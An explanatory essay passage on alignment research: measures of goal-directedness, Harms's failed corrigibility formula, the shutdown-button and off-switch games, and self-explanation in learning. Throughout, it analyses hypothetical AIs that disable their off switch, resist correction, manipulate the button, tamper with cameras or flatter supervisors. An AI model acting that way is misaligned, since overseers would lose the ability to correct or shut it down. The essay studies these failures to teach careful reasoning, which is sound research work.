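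Later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called the past year's ideas on the subject "confused and confusing" and restated them without formulas. Shimi still thought behaviour was the right place to start, because people fear what a goal-directed system might do, such as resisting correction. Even a definition based on the system's internal structure would have to imply something about its behaviour. Shimi said this view could fail if it proved impossible, or too difficult, to formalize the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems show.

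One commenter objected that a system with a goal could behave in almost any way for a while to deceive people, a difficulty that better formulas may not solve. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it, but wasn't sure that anyone could detect the deception before then.

### Formal measures since 2021

A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, avoids the particular mistake that Wentworth found. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also starting from Dennett's idea. To measure how far a mouse is pursuing cheese, one imagines model mice at every level of success in getting it, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. The real mouse's score is how much better the most accurate of these models predicts its behavior than a coin toss does.

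Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model mouse also does so 80% of the time. The accuracy of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is −0.50 for this model and −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the model's accuracy is 0 and the mouse's score is 0.69.

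Adding 90 to the value of both getting and missing the cheese doesn't change the score, because a model mouse's choices depend only on the difference between the two values. Doubling both values doesn't change the score either, since a model mouse that cares half as much about each point will make the same choices. MacDermott and colleagues made this a requirement and proved that their measure meets it. They also showed that a simpler formula would fail because doubling the values would make a mouse look more goal-directed. The requirement has a long history. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if maximizing a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The preferences determine that function only up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

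The measure doesn't fully pass Wentworth's more general test, however. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for pursuing it, because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the fleeing mouse could get a negative score instead, and say that they left the sign out for simplicity. So two plausible formulas still give different answers.

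Their experiments also show that the measure doesn't depend only on how well a system performs. In a small grid world with a cliff, a goal square and wind, systems scored lower as their behaviour became more random. But when the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, even systems that behaved perfectly scored lower for pursuing it, because more strategies now did well and doing well was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When the researchers measured the pursuit of any goal instead of this particular one, the scores stayed high, because the systems headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal.

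The score also depends on which outcomes researchers choose. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for pursuing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how far a language model pursues the text it writes would not reveal much. The score may also be misleadingly low if researchers leave out the outcome a system is actually pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as evidence about goal-directedness, with a low score meaning only that the chosen outcomes provide little evidence.

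*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes two cases where the mouse's route makes no difference. In one there is no cheese, and in the other a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In both cases, searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. The 2024 measure gives a score of 0 when there is no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so every mouse counts as equally goal-directed towards cheese. This isn't a strong objection if a score of 0 only means that there is no evidence, and they say themselves that such technical problems would be easy to fix.

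Their other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that reaches the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, food in general, or to stop another mouse from eating it. Changing the maze can test some of these possibilities, but each can be divided into more specific ones. A second mouse adds another problem. If it sees the first turn away from the cheese, it must work out whether the first has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing, and its best move depends on the answer. The 2024 measure was designed for a single agent whose surroundings don't reason about it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score describes only how well a particular model fits a system.

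They also looked for goals inside neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but a method that fails on raw numbers might work on something more informative, such as a network's activity while it performs a task.

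*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour and internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grids towards a goal square. It compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal.

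The key shows how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour alone. The model might have had the key as a goal, expected to find a door, or merely associated keys with puzzles of this kind. Arghal and colleagues say there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. Their internal map helps because they can compare the model's moves with where it seemed to represent objects as well as where they actually were. But they tested one fairly small model, on a task where it could see the whole grid.

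Researchers also disagree about whether agency is an objective property of a system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a system counts as an agent only relative to a frame, meaning a set of arbitrary choices such as where to draw the line between the system and its surroundings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, and proposes that only systems capable of the highest of three kinds of information processing can have it. If agency does depend on the frame, it may be impossible to find the single formula Wentworth demands until people agree on one, and a learner who can't settle on a definition hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

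In September 2026, Levine still described agency as "pending a definition". One obstacle is that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. A mouse that runs away from the cheese may dislike cheese, or it may love cheese and believe that the cheese is on the other side. Without further assumptions, no amount of observed behaviour can settle which goal and which beliefs a system has.

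## A formula for corrigibility that failed on a toy problem

Shimi's formula ran into trouble when a reader asked why it had that form and not another. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, had a different problem when he tried to write a formula for corrigibility. Each main part had a sensible reason behind it, but the formula still rewarded something that would horrify him.

### The shutdown button

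Before Harms's attempt, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) listed in *Corrigibility* four things a corrigible AI should do. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It should stay correctable when it rewrites its own code or builds other AIs.

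They then studied one small part of this, an AI with an ordinary goal and a shutdown button. If the AI scores too few points for shutting down when someone presses the button, it does better by stopping people from pressing it. If it scores too many, it does better by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose. So they tried to make the AI indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Whenever someone presses it, an adjustment brings the AI's score to what the AI would have expected if nobody had.

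The formula fails on a coin toss. Suppose the AI's ordinary goal gives it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10 points, and the adjustment makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. It also won't give up even a fraction of a point to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button.

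Soares and colleagues published these failures with the proposal and concluded that even the button problem remained unsolved. A learner who had read about indifference but not the coin toss could easily have thought indifference solved the problem.

### One simple property

Nine years later, Harms wrote in *0. CAST* (2024) that he had been "deeply confused" about corrigibility. For most of his career he had seen it as a grab-bag of properties that were nice in theory, hard to get in practice and perhaps incompatible with agency. He now thought it was a single, fairly simple property that produces obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be shut down. On this view, a corrigible AI treats itself as a flawed tool and tries to give its principal, the person it answers to, the power to fix its flaws.

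CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", the proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, since any other goal would give the AI a reason to resist correction. Harms later compared assembling corrigibility from pieces, such as obedience to a shutdown button, to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, recommended the approach for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses.

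Harms suspected that many researchers who encountered corrigibility would "mistakenly believe that they understand it" and think they were building it into their systems. By his own account, he had just got over a long confusion himself. He also thought that people could get a rich intuitive understanding of corrigibility without too much trouble, and that his own intuition led straightforwardly to a mathematical measure. But he wrote that the measure was still lacking and almost certainly didn't capture what he meant.

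### A formula for power

The measure starts with a person's power, meaning how well things go by that person's values because of their actions. Harms illustrated it with a queen called Alice, whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she rates pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time, and the servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, so her average meal is worth 44.5. If her orders followed someone else's randomly chosen tastes, she could expect 13.3, the average of the three foods. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants never made mistakes, it would be about 57.

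Now suppose the servants ignore Alice's orders, read her face and always bring pizza. She eats better than ever, but nothing she does makes any difference, and Harms wanted a measure that would count her as powerless. He therefore separated her orders from her tastes in the formula. In the calculation, Alice gives the order that her real tastes would lead to, but the servants observe different tastes, chosen at random. Servants who follow orders still bring pizza, while those who read faces bring whatever the random tastes call for, so her power over them comes out at 0.

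The formula is easier to read if one assumes that people's orders always reveal the values behind them and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Write f(w, o) for the outcome the AI produces when a person has values w and gives an order that expresses values o. Then

power = average over v and w of [ v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w)) ]

Here v(…) is how good an outcome is by the values v. Both v and w are drawn at random from a fixed list of possible values, with simpler ones more likely. In the first term, the person has values w but the order expresses v. The subtracted term is a baseline in which the order expresses the person's own values, w. Harms's full score for corrigibility combined the power an AI adds, relative to doing nothing, and a penalty for changing what the person values.

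The formula also matched Harms's intuition about force, as it had for clumsy servants, perfect servants and mind readers. If an AI makes everyone order pizza whatever their values, because pizza is easy to provide, the formula's two parts are equal and the person has no power.

### Why ruin scores higher than obedience

Harms expected an AI that maximised power to be obedient. To do well on the first part, it has to give people what they order. In the subtracted part, the AI can see w but has no information about v, so it seemed unable to make things much worse by v's standards.

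But the AI doesn't need to know v, because it can choose an outcome that nearly everybody would hate. It can also tell the two parts apart, because the order always matches the person's values in the subtracted part and usually doesn't in the first. So the AI can obey whenever the order and the values differ, and choose the hated outcome whenever they agree.

We can check this by hand in a small example with invented numbers. Suppose there are only two possible sets of values, A and B, which are equally likely. Under each set, its own best outcome is worth 1, the other set's best outcome is worth 0, and ruin is worth −10.

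| v | w | An AI that always obeys | An AI that ruins everything when order and values match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| A | B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| B | A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| B | B | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Average without the subtracted part | | 1 | −4.5 |

In the row where v is A and w is B, the first part of the formula has someone with values B give an order that expresses A. Both AIs deliver A's favourite, which scores 1 under A. In the subtracted part, the same person gives an order that expresses B. The obedient AI delivers B's favourite, which scores 0 under A. The other AI causes ruin, which scores −10 under A, so subtracting it adds 10.

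The ruinous AI behaves well only when people's orders don't match their values. Real people mostly ask for things they want, so in practice it would wreck the world almost every time. A doctor paid according to how much better treated patients do than untreated ones could earn more by making the untreated patients sicker. Harms's formula creates a similar incentive, except that the treated patients are imaginary and the untreated ones are everybody who exists.

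Any negative score for ruin gives the same result as −10. If both sets of values give ruin a score of r, the second AI averages (1 − r) ÷ 2, which is more than 0.5 whenever r is below zero. Its average rises as the outcome gets worse, so it has a reason to look for the worst outcome available. Harms concluded that such an AI would make itself incorrigible, take over the Earth and possibly torture people. Adding more sets of values doesn't fix the problem. With a hundred equally likely sets that follow the same pattern, obedience scores 0.99 and ruin scores 10.89.

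The obvious repair is to delete the subtracted part, which puts obedience ahead again in the table, 1 to −4.5. With a hundred sets of values, however, the scores are much closer, at 1 to 0.89, because the order and the values then match in only one draw out of a hundred. Harms's worry about this repair was that an AI given an ambiguous order might gather power for itself until the person clarified it. The AI would do well by pursuing whatever most values have in common, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources.

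Harms also considered a version in which the AI would gain nothing from knowing the person's real values. This is the right goal in the two-value example, because an AI that knows only the order can't do better than obey it. But the new formula was more complicated, it still had a minus sign in front of somebody's values, and he didn't think it cleanly captured what power means. A real AI could also still know the person's values even if the model left that knowledge out. Harms dropped the formula except as a cautionary tale. One reviewer of the 2024 posts still expects some repair to work, perhaps a comparison with the better of two baselines, and would like somebody to test it.

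### How the flaw came to light

Harms published the formula on 9 June 2024 and withdrew it on 19 November 2025, in a post called "Serious Flaws in CAST". Nobody had pointed out the problem in the seventeen months between. He put warnings on the original posts, and *0. CAST* now has a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

He found the flaw by accident, while thinking about a toy problem that a reader who posts as Towards_Keeperhood had asked him to work through. This reader had already been more careful than most. They had asked why the AI wouldn't manipulate the person's orders and received the answer about pizza. They replied that the single-step case now looked fine, and asked about an AI that gets one instruction and later a second. But the flaw is in the single-step case. A good answer to one objection had made the formula look sound, even though that answer had nothing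 to do with the flaw.

According to Harms, none of the other researchers who read the work had noticed the failure either. He said that few people had looked closely at the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had seriously checked it. A LessWrong moderator who disagreed with much of the series still called it the best case for corrigibility they had seen. Another reader, who thinks about it more than about all the other LessWrong posts of 2024 combined, admitted to paying little attention to the formalism. For a learner deciding whether to trust a piece of mathematics, it matters much more whether anyone has tried to find flaws in it than whether people recommend the essay around it.

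The sums in the table take a few minutes. It is harder to think of an AI that treats matching and mismatched orders differently, and picturing an obedient servant doesn't bring one to mind. In all of the examples, Harms started with a familiar way of treating a queen and arrived at the score the formula gives it. The flaw appears when one starts with the score and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. Soares and colleagues had worked from score to behaviour when they came up with the arm that presses the button.

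### The bowl and the engine

In his November post, Harms also withdrew his support for two arguments that involved no formula. One, which he shared with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was that corrigibility has an "attractor basin". On this view, a nearly corrigible AI should help its makers find and fix its remaining faults, so it would tend to become more corrigible, as a ball that lands anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom.

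Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, convinced Harms that the picture of a bowl hides a difficulty. *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), a recorded discussion in which Gillen doubts that CAST would make superintelligent AI behave better, came out five days before the retraction. Two AIs can be near each other in how they behave or in how they are built. A small change to a network's internal numbers may greatly change how corrigible it is, and a small gain in corrigibility may require a large change to the network. Harms imagined that neural networks could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, so that the last step would require an almost entirely new kind of mind. A person could therefore find the bowl perfectly clear while using "near" in two senses, with no wrong number to reveal the mistake.

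A commenter replied that developers who make a big change only need to be careful to land in the bowl again. Another reader asked how anyone could tell whether they were in it. The first commenter suggested, among other things, supervisors who understand corrigibility well and tools for monitoring what the AI is thinking. The commenter also doubted that the bowl was stable, because an AI that flatters its supervisors might earn slightly more reward than one that is honestly corrigible.

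The other argument was that developers could get to corrigibility by repeatedly noticing flaws and fixing them. Harms now expects this feedback to run out long before an AI is reliably corrigible. He compares it to a mechanic replacing engine parts until a grinding noise stops, which doesn't prove that the fault is gone. The mechanic can then drive the car to find out, but releasing a very powerful AI to find out might be a mistake nobody could undo. Developers would therefore need a theory of what to check beforehand. Without one, they would end up with something that looked safer and safer without being safe. Harms credits this point to Gillen and to John Wentworth, the critic of Shimi's formula, though he wasn't sure Wentworth would endorse his version. One reader thought it was an objection to current ways of training and testing AI, not to CAST in particular.

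When learners revise a definition after every objection until the objections stop, they don't know whether the definition is right or they just can't think of any more objections.

### Whether Harms was overconfident

Harms had warned others about thinking they understood corrigibility, and there is some evidence that he didn't understand it himself. In 2024 he wrote that his measure gave a better solution to the shutdown-button problem than any he had seen elsewhere. One reader, who had taken the opening posts to be optimistic, felt let down on later learning that the part of the formula meant to prevent manipulation didn't work. Harms apologised and asked which passages had given the wrong impression.

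But he had also warned his readers extensively. He named the post with the formula "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility" and called his measure assuredly wrong. He listed specific faults. For example, the AI might avoid discussing the history of philosophy because this could change someone's values, and the formula doesn't cover what to do if the principal dies. He expected subtler faults that he couldn't see, and wrote that it would be a grave mistake to put such measures at the heart of training a powerful AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded a month before the retraction, he called the CAST agenda as a whole "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow AI development down.

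He had already been suspicious of the subtracted term, which later made the formula fail. In the 2024 post, he mentioned as somewhat worrying that, because of this term, an AI could add to people's power by making worlds arranged to suit one set of values look terrible by the standards of others. He wrote that this probably needed more thought, but he didn't work out how an AI would exploit the term.

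The case is therefore better evidence of a hidden gap than of overconfidence. If a psychologist had asked Harms in 2024 to rate his trust in the formula, he would probably have given a low number, and the drop after November 2025 might have looked small. His doubts were justified but too general to help him find the mistake. The same is probably true of a learner who admits to being unsure about corrigibility, since the admission doesn't show them or their mentor which step is wrong. This is also only one case, and it is public because Harms wrote about his own error, while there is no such record for formulas that were never tested on a toy problem.

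Harms still believes in CAST. He argues that corrigibility is a simpler target than human values, and that a near miss on corrigibility might be recoverable, while a near miss on human values could be catastrophic. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he repeated this argument and his hope that imperfectly corrigible AIs will help reveal their own flaws, now with support from tools for controlling AIs and looking inside them. The fund, which he manages, gave $132,000 to eight applicants in its first round (*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, 2026).

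People have kept proposing formulas for corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) presents what Nayebi calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model in which a person can turn an AI off. The AI gets five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having few side effects on the world and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no gain on a later one can make up for a loss on an earlier one. The theorems establish how such an AI behaves in the game, but people who define corrigibility differently will still disagree about whether the five scores capture it.

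Harms uses "corrigibility" in a broad sense. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), he complains that many people think it means controlling an AI so tightly that it has to submit, or reduce it to shutting down on request. He cares about what the AI wants to do, including whether it points out its own flaws unprompted. Even the colleagues in his hand-picked research group seem confused about the basics to him, and he writes, "To a first order, nobody understands corrigibility, including me." He still recommends writing it down in mathematics, which he thinks has a limited role in building today's AI systems but is extremely valuable for testing intuitions.

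He received more than a hundred applications, and he thought most of the applicants clearly didn't understand the concept either. He was especially wary of those who cited CAST without seeming to have thought about it, since an AI assistant could have supplied the reference. He wants applicants who have read his work to tell him what they made of it and what they think he failed to answer.

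## Asking the learner for a mechanism

A learner who understands corrigibility and one who has only read about it may write the same sentence about it, because both know the word and what the property is for. A mentor can often tell them apart by asking how an AI comes to behave corrigibly. The mentor asks the learner to give the steps that lead to the claimed outcome, without using the key word or its synonyms, and to say what would make each step fail.

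A learner who can't use the words "corrigible", "obedient" or "deferential" can't explain why the AI accepts correction by saying it is that kind of AI. The request for steps is close to what Rozenblit and Keil asked of people who thought they understood zippers. The question about failure comes from how some alignment researchers test their own ideas and has no counterpart in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure.

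### Where the questions come from

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the ban on using a term in *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* (2008). The idea comes from Taboo, a game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or a few related words. Yudkowsky's version is stricter because it also rules out unlisted synonyms and newly coined phrases that do the same job. For example, a speaker might describe a baseball bat as a tapering piece of wood, thin enough at one end to grip.

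Yudkowsky also gives an example in which the word "education" may keep students from noticing that they forget most of the material after each exam. They are more likely to notice if they have to describe what they do at university without the words "education" and "degree".

A learner might say that an AI will resist shutdown because it has the goal of finishing its task. If a mentor bans the words "goal", "want" and "aim", the learner might instead say that training strengthened whatever the AI did in the runs it finished, and that it didn't finish the runs in which somebody switched it off. This version leaves a lot out and may be false, but the mentor can now ask whether anybody ever switched the AI off during training. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares such a ban to what philosophers call "unpacking", which means expanding a doubtful term into its parts instead of replacing it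 with another term.

The question about failure resembles the approach Paul Christiano describes in *My research methodology* (2021), which alternates between inventing a method for training AI safely and inventing a plausible story in which that method goes badly wrong. In one method, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it carried out a plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to choose plans that people will rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people do and finds a plan to tamper with the cameras so that they show something better than any future it could really bring about.

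Christiano then adds details to the failure story, such as which computer settings the AI would change and how an outside attacker could exploit them, to see whether it holds together. If he can't think of a failure story, he adds detail to the method, because a concrete method is easier to break than a vague one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, named the two roles in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it works badly. A newcomer who worked on the report's problem in early 2022 wrote that most of its value had come from seeing ARC use this method on real proposals.

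Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, applied the game to conceptual work in "Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion", dated September 2022 on LessWrong. Demski sees the players as partners, with the builder guarding against throwing out good ideas and the breaker against accepting bad ones. The best objections rule out many similar proposals at once. A small technical objection is good news, since a breaker who thought the whole idea was hopeless should have said so first. Words such as "optimization" and "values" keep coming up in these games, which Demski takes as a sign that confusion about them is holding people back.

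John Wentworth, the critic of Shimi's formula, turned proposing and breaking into a group exercise called the "game tree of alignment". According to *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account, groups of two or three open a shared document. One person lists as many alignment proposals as possible, and the others write objections underneath. The first person adds repairs under the objections, the others object to the repairs, and so on. Four weeks later, the participants did a similar exercise and looked for failures that kept appearing under different proposals. Wentworth considers these recurring failures the core problems.

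The participant found that playing quickly requires already knowing the proposals and their weaknesses, and suggested that beginners look them up as they go. Wentworth designed the exercise because he thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends or minor problems. Participants told him the workshops were valuable, but he didn't know whether the skills lasted.

### One exchange, worked through

The following exchange and its numbers are constructed. A learner says that an AI that is unsure of our wishes will let us switch it off, because it will be humble. The mentor bans "humble", "corrigible" and "defer", and asks for the steps. The learner offers four:

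1. The AI is trying to do what is good for a person, and has an action in mind that may be good or bad.
2. The person knows which it is.
3. If the AI waits, the person will allow a good action and switch the AI off before a bad one.
4. The AI therefore expects a better result from waiting than from acting, so it leaves the switch alone.

Suppose the AI thinks the action has a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 to the person and a probability of 0.4 of being worth −10. Switching the AI off is worth 0. Then

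acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

So far the learner is right, and has reinvented a known model. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait for their decision. They prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

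Waiting helps because the robot learns something about the action from the person's decision. If lightning had an even chance of switching the robot off, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only half of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this comparison to explain why the robot has to treat the person's choice as evidence about what is good for that person.

The mentor now asks what would make each step fail. The learner starts with step 2, since people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly one time in ten, they will stop some good actions and allow some bad ones:

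waiting = 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−10) = 5

This is still well above 2, so the learner might reasonably conclude that the argument can survive human error. But the mentor then asks about step 1, specifically what happens once the AI has watched people long enough to be certain that the action is worth +10. Acting is now worth 10, while waiting is worth 9 because one time in ten the person would mistakenly switch the AI off. The AI does better by acting, even if it has to disable the switch first.

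| AI's probability that the action is good | How often the person is wrong | Acting | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Never | 2 | 6 | Waiting |
| 0.6 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 5 | Waiting |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 1 | Never | 10 | 10 | Equal |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 9 | Acting |

Neither the AI's certainty nor the person's mistakes are enough to break the argument alone, so a learner who considers them one at a time could miss the problem. If the AI's probability that the action is good is p and the person's error rate is e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better than acting only when 1 − p is greater than e, meaning that the AI thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. (This simple rule depends on the good and bad outcomes being the same size.)

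Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version of the last row, that when an AI is certain of what the person wants, waiting is its best choice only if the person always judges correctly. They think an AI should sometimes refuse to hand over the decision. For instance, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any beliefs the AI might have and any rate of human error. A mistake in their main theorem shows why it helps to put numbers into a mechanism. The printed formula for the value of waiting multiplies the bad outcome by the chance that the person judges correctly. It should use the chance that they judge wrongly, as the proof does. With the numbers in the second row, the printed formula makes waiting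 worth 1.8 instead of 5, so the AI would act. With a person who never errs, it gives 2, as if that person never stopped a bad action.

Step 4 has a different weakness. Waiting is valuable because the person knows something the AI doesn't, but the AI might be able to learn it another way. Once an AI has learned all it can about people's wishes, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. If it expects to reach that point, it may have a reason to protect itself now. Researchers call this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) credits it to MIRI, which raised it against the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game.

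Suppose the AI in the second row could disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and act only if it is. Its expected value would be 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 5 for waiting. So even an AI that is currently unsure might disable the switch, as long as finding out lowers its expected value by less than 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility.

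If the AI has learned people's wishes correctly, people may lose nothing when it stops listening to them. The danger is that it becomes certain of something false. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programmer's error in the AI's model of human values removes the AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. In the last row, suppose the action is really worth −10. The AI calculates that waiting would leave the person 1 point worse off. Waiting would actually leave them 9 points better off on average, because they would stop the action nine times in ten.

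*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that if the person is fallible, an AI that isn't uncertain will disable the switch. The model covers only one encounter, so it doesn't show what happens over many, when the AI would have time to learn.

The learner can now make a narrower claim, that an AI will let a person switch it off while it thinks the person is more likely to be right and it has no better way to find out. The learner had originally assumed that the AI would always be unsure. Because the four steps followed from one another and had no obvious gap, a mentor who asked only for the steps would probably have left the learner more confident in a claim that was too broad.

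### What explaining does for learning

Educational psychologists have run many experiments on "self-explanation", which means explaining material to oneself while studying it. In an early study of eight college students, the four who did better on physics problems had averaged 15.3 explanations per worked example, compared with 2.8 for the other four. The better four might simply have been stronger students, so Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, prompted some students to explain and compared them with others who got no prompts.

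Chi and colleagues had fourteen eighth-graders read a 101-sentence passage about the circulatory system and explain each sentence after reading it. Ten others read the passage twice, to make the time roughly equal. The students who explained improved more between tests given before and after the reading. The researchers chose a good textbook, but like all the ones they examined, it left out many connections. For instance, it described the valves in veins without saying why the pulmonary vein has none. Students have to work out such connections themselves, and explaining each sentence gives them a reason to try.

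The students who explained the most all ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, while many of the others didn't. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two groups because the students themselves determined how much they explained. The study also had only 24 students.

Later research gives a better estimate of the benefit. Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results from 64 research reports and found an average effect of 0.55, meaning that prompting students to explain raised their scores by about half a standard deviation. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, breaks this down by what the prompts asked for:

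| What students had to do | Effect | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualize the material | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain it | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify something | 0.42 | 20 |
| Comment on their own understanding | 0.19 | 3 |

The last effect comes from three studies and is too small to distinguish from zero. The British Psychological Society offers a sensible explanation, that people who describe their own understanding aren't making connections within the material. The results in the table also support asking a learner what the AI does next rather than whether they follow. None of the categories covers asking what would make a step fail, so the mentor's most useful question has the least direct support from this research.

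In a meta-analysis of experiments on mathematics teaching, prompting students to explain produced small to moderate gains on tests taken straight after the lesson. There is much less evidence that the gains last or that they appear in ordinary classrooms. The immediate gains were larger when students had help producing good explanations, which is encouraging for mentors. In some experiments, though, the prompts had no effect on learning or harmed it.

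These students were learning subjects with known answers, so a student who works out why the pulmonary vein has no valve can check the answer in a better textbook. But a learner who fills a gap in an account of corrigibility may fill it with a guess, and so practise an explanation that could be wrong.

Correcting people's view of their own understanding may take much less work than improving that understanding. In *Reflecting on explanatory ability* (2016), Johnson, Murphy and Messer asked people, before they rated their understanding of something, to think briefly about how well they could explain it step by step. In nine experiments, this reduced overestimates nearly as much as writing a full explanation and took about a twentieth of the time. It worked for complex objects and political policies, but not for simple objects. People seem to have used the pause to judge how complicated the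 object or policy was.

This is compatible with the poor result for students who commented on their own understanding, because Bisra and colleagues measured how much students learned, while Johnson and colleagues measured how accurately people rated themselves. A learner deciding whether to build on an idea about agency could spend half a minute imagining explaining it, and ask for a mentor's time only if the explanation seems hard to give. Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the exercise merely made people more cautious about everything, and concluded that it didn't, whereas Meyers and colleagues later found a general loss of confidence after full explanations.

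### Pressing too early

Mentors who ask for a mechanism behind every idea may cause learners to abandon some good ones. Faraday would probably have done badly if someone had banned his vocabulary and asked him to explain each step. Wentworth warns that vague ideas are brittle, and that a listener can easily replace one with a different idea without either person noticing. He credits Soares with the view that turning an intuition into mathematics involves at most two people, and that the second should only help the first express it. In Wentworth's workshops, the helper asks for examples and repeats back what they have understood, but doesn't suggest solutions or point out failures.

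Wentworth wants to protect the content of the idea from other people's opinions about it. He isn't recommending gentleness, since he thinks practically nobody is annoying enough about demanding concrete examples. His concern suggests an order for the mentor's questions. Banning the word and asking for steps are fairly safe from the start because they mostly bring out what the learner already thinks. Asking what would make a step fail is safer once the learner can state the steps.

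A strict critic could have thrown away something valuable in Christiano's own work. One of his failure stories involved an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in very fine physical detail. Working through it, he found this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the AI's own computer. He kept the story and changed the AI to one that reasons more roughly about some things but still uses concepts unfamiliar to people, and the same alignment difficulty came back.

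Alex Turner, who objected to words like "reward", has a related complaint about proposing and breaking. In his experience, people treat each speculative danger as a decisive refutation, and so explore strange and complicated proposals while ignoring simple ones that might work. Demski replied that the builder can answer an objection by arguing that it is unlikely or running an experiment, and can return to an abandoned idea if the others get stuck. Turner agreed that he was criticizing how he had seen people use the method. The newcomer who praised ARC's report had a similar doubt, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how likely they were to help.

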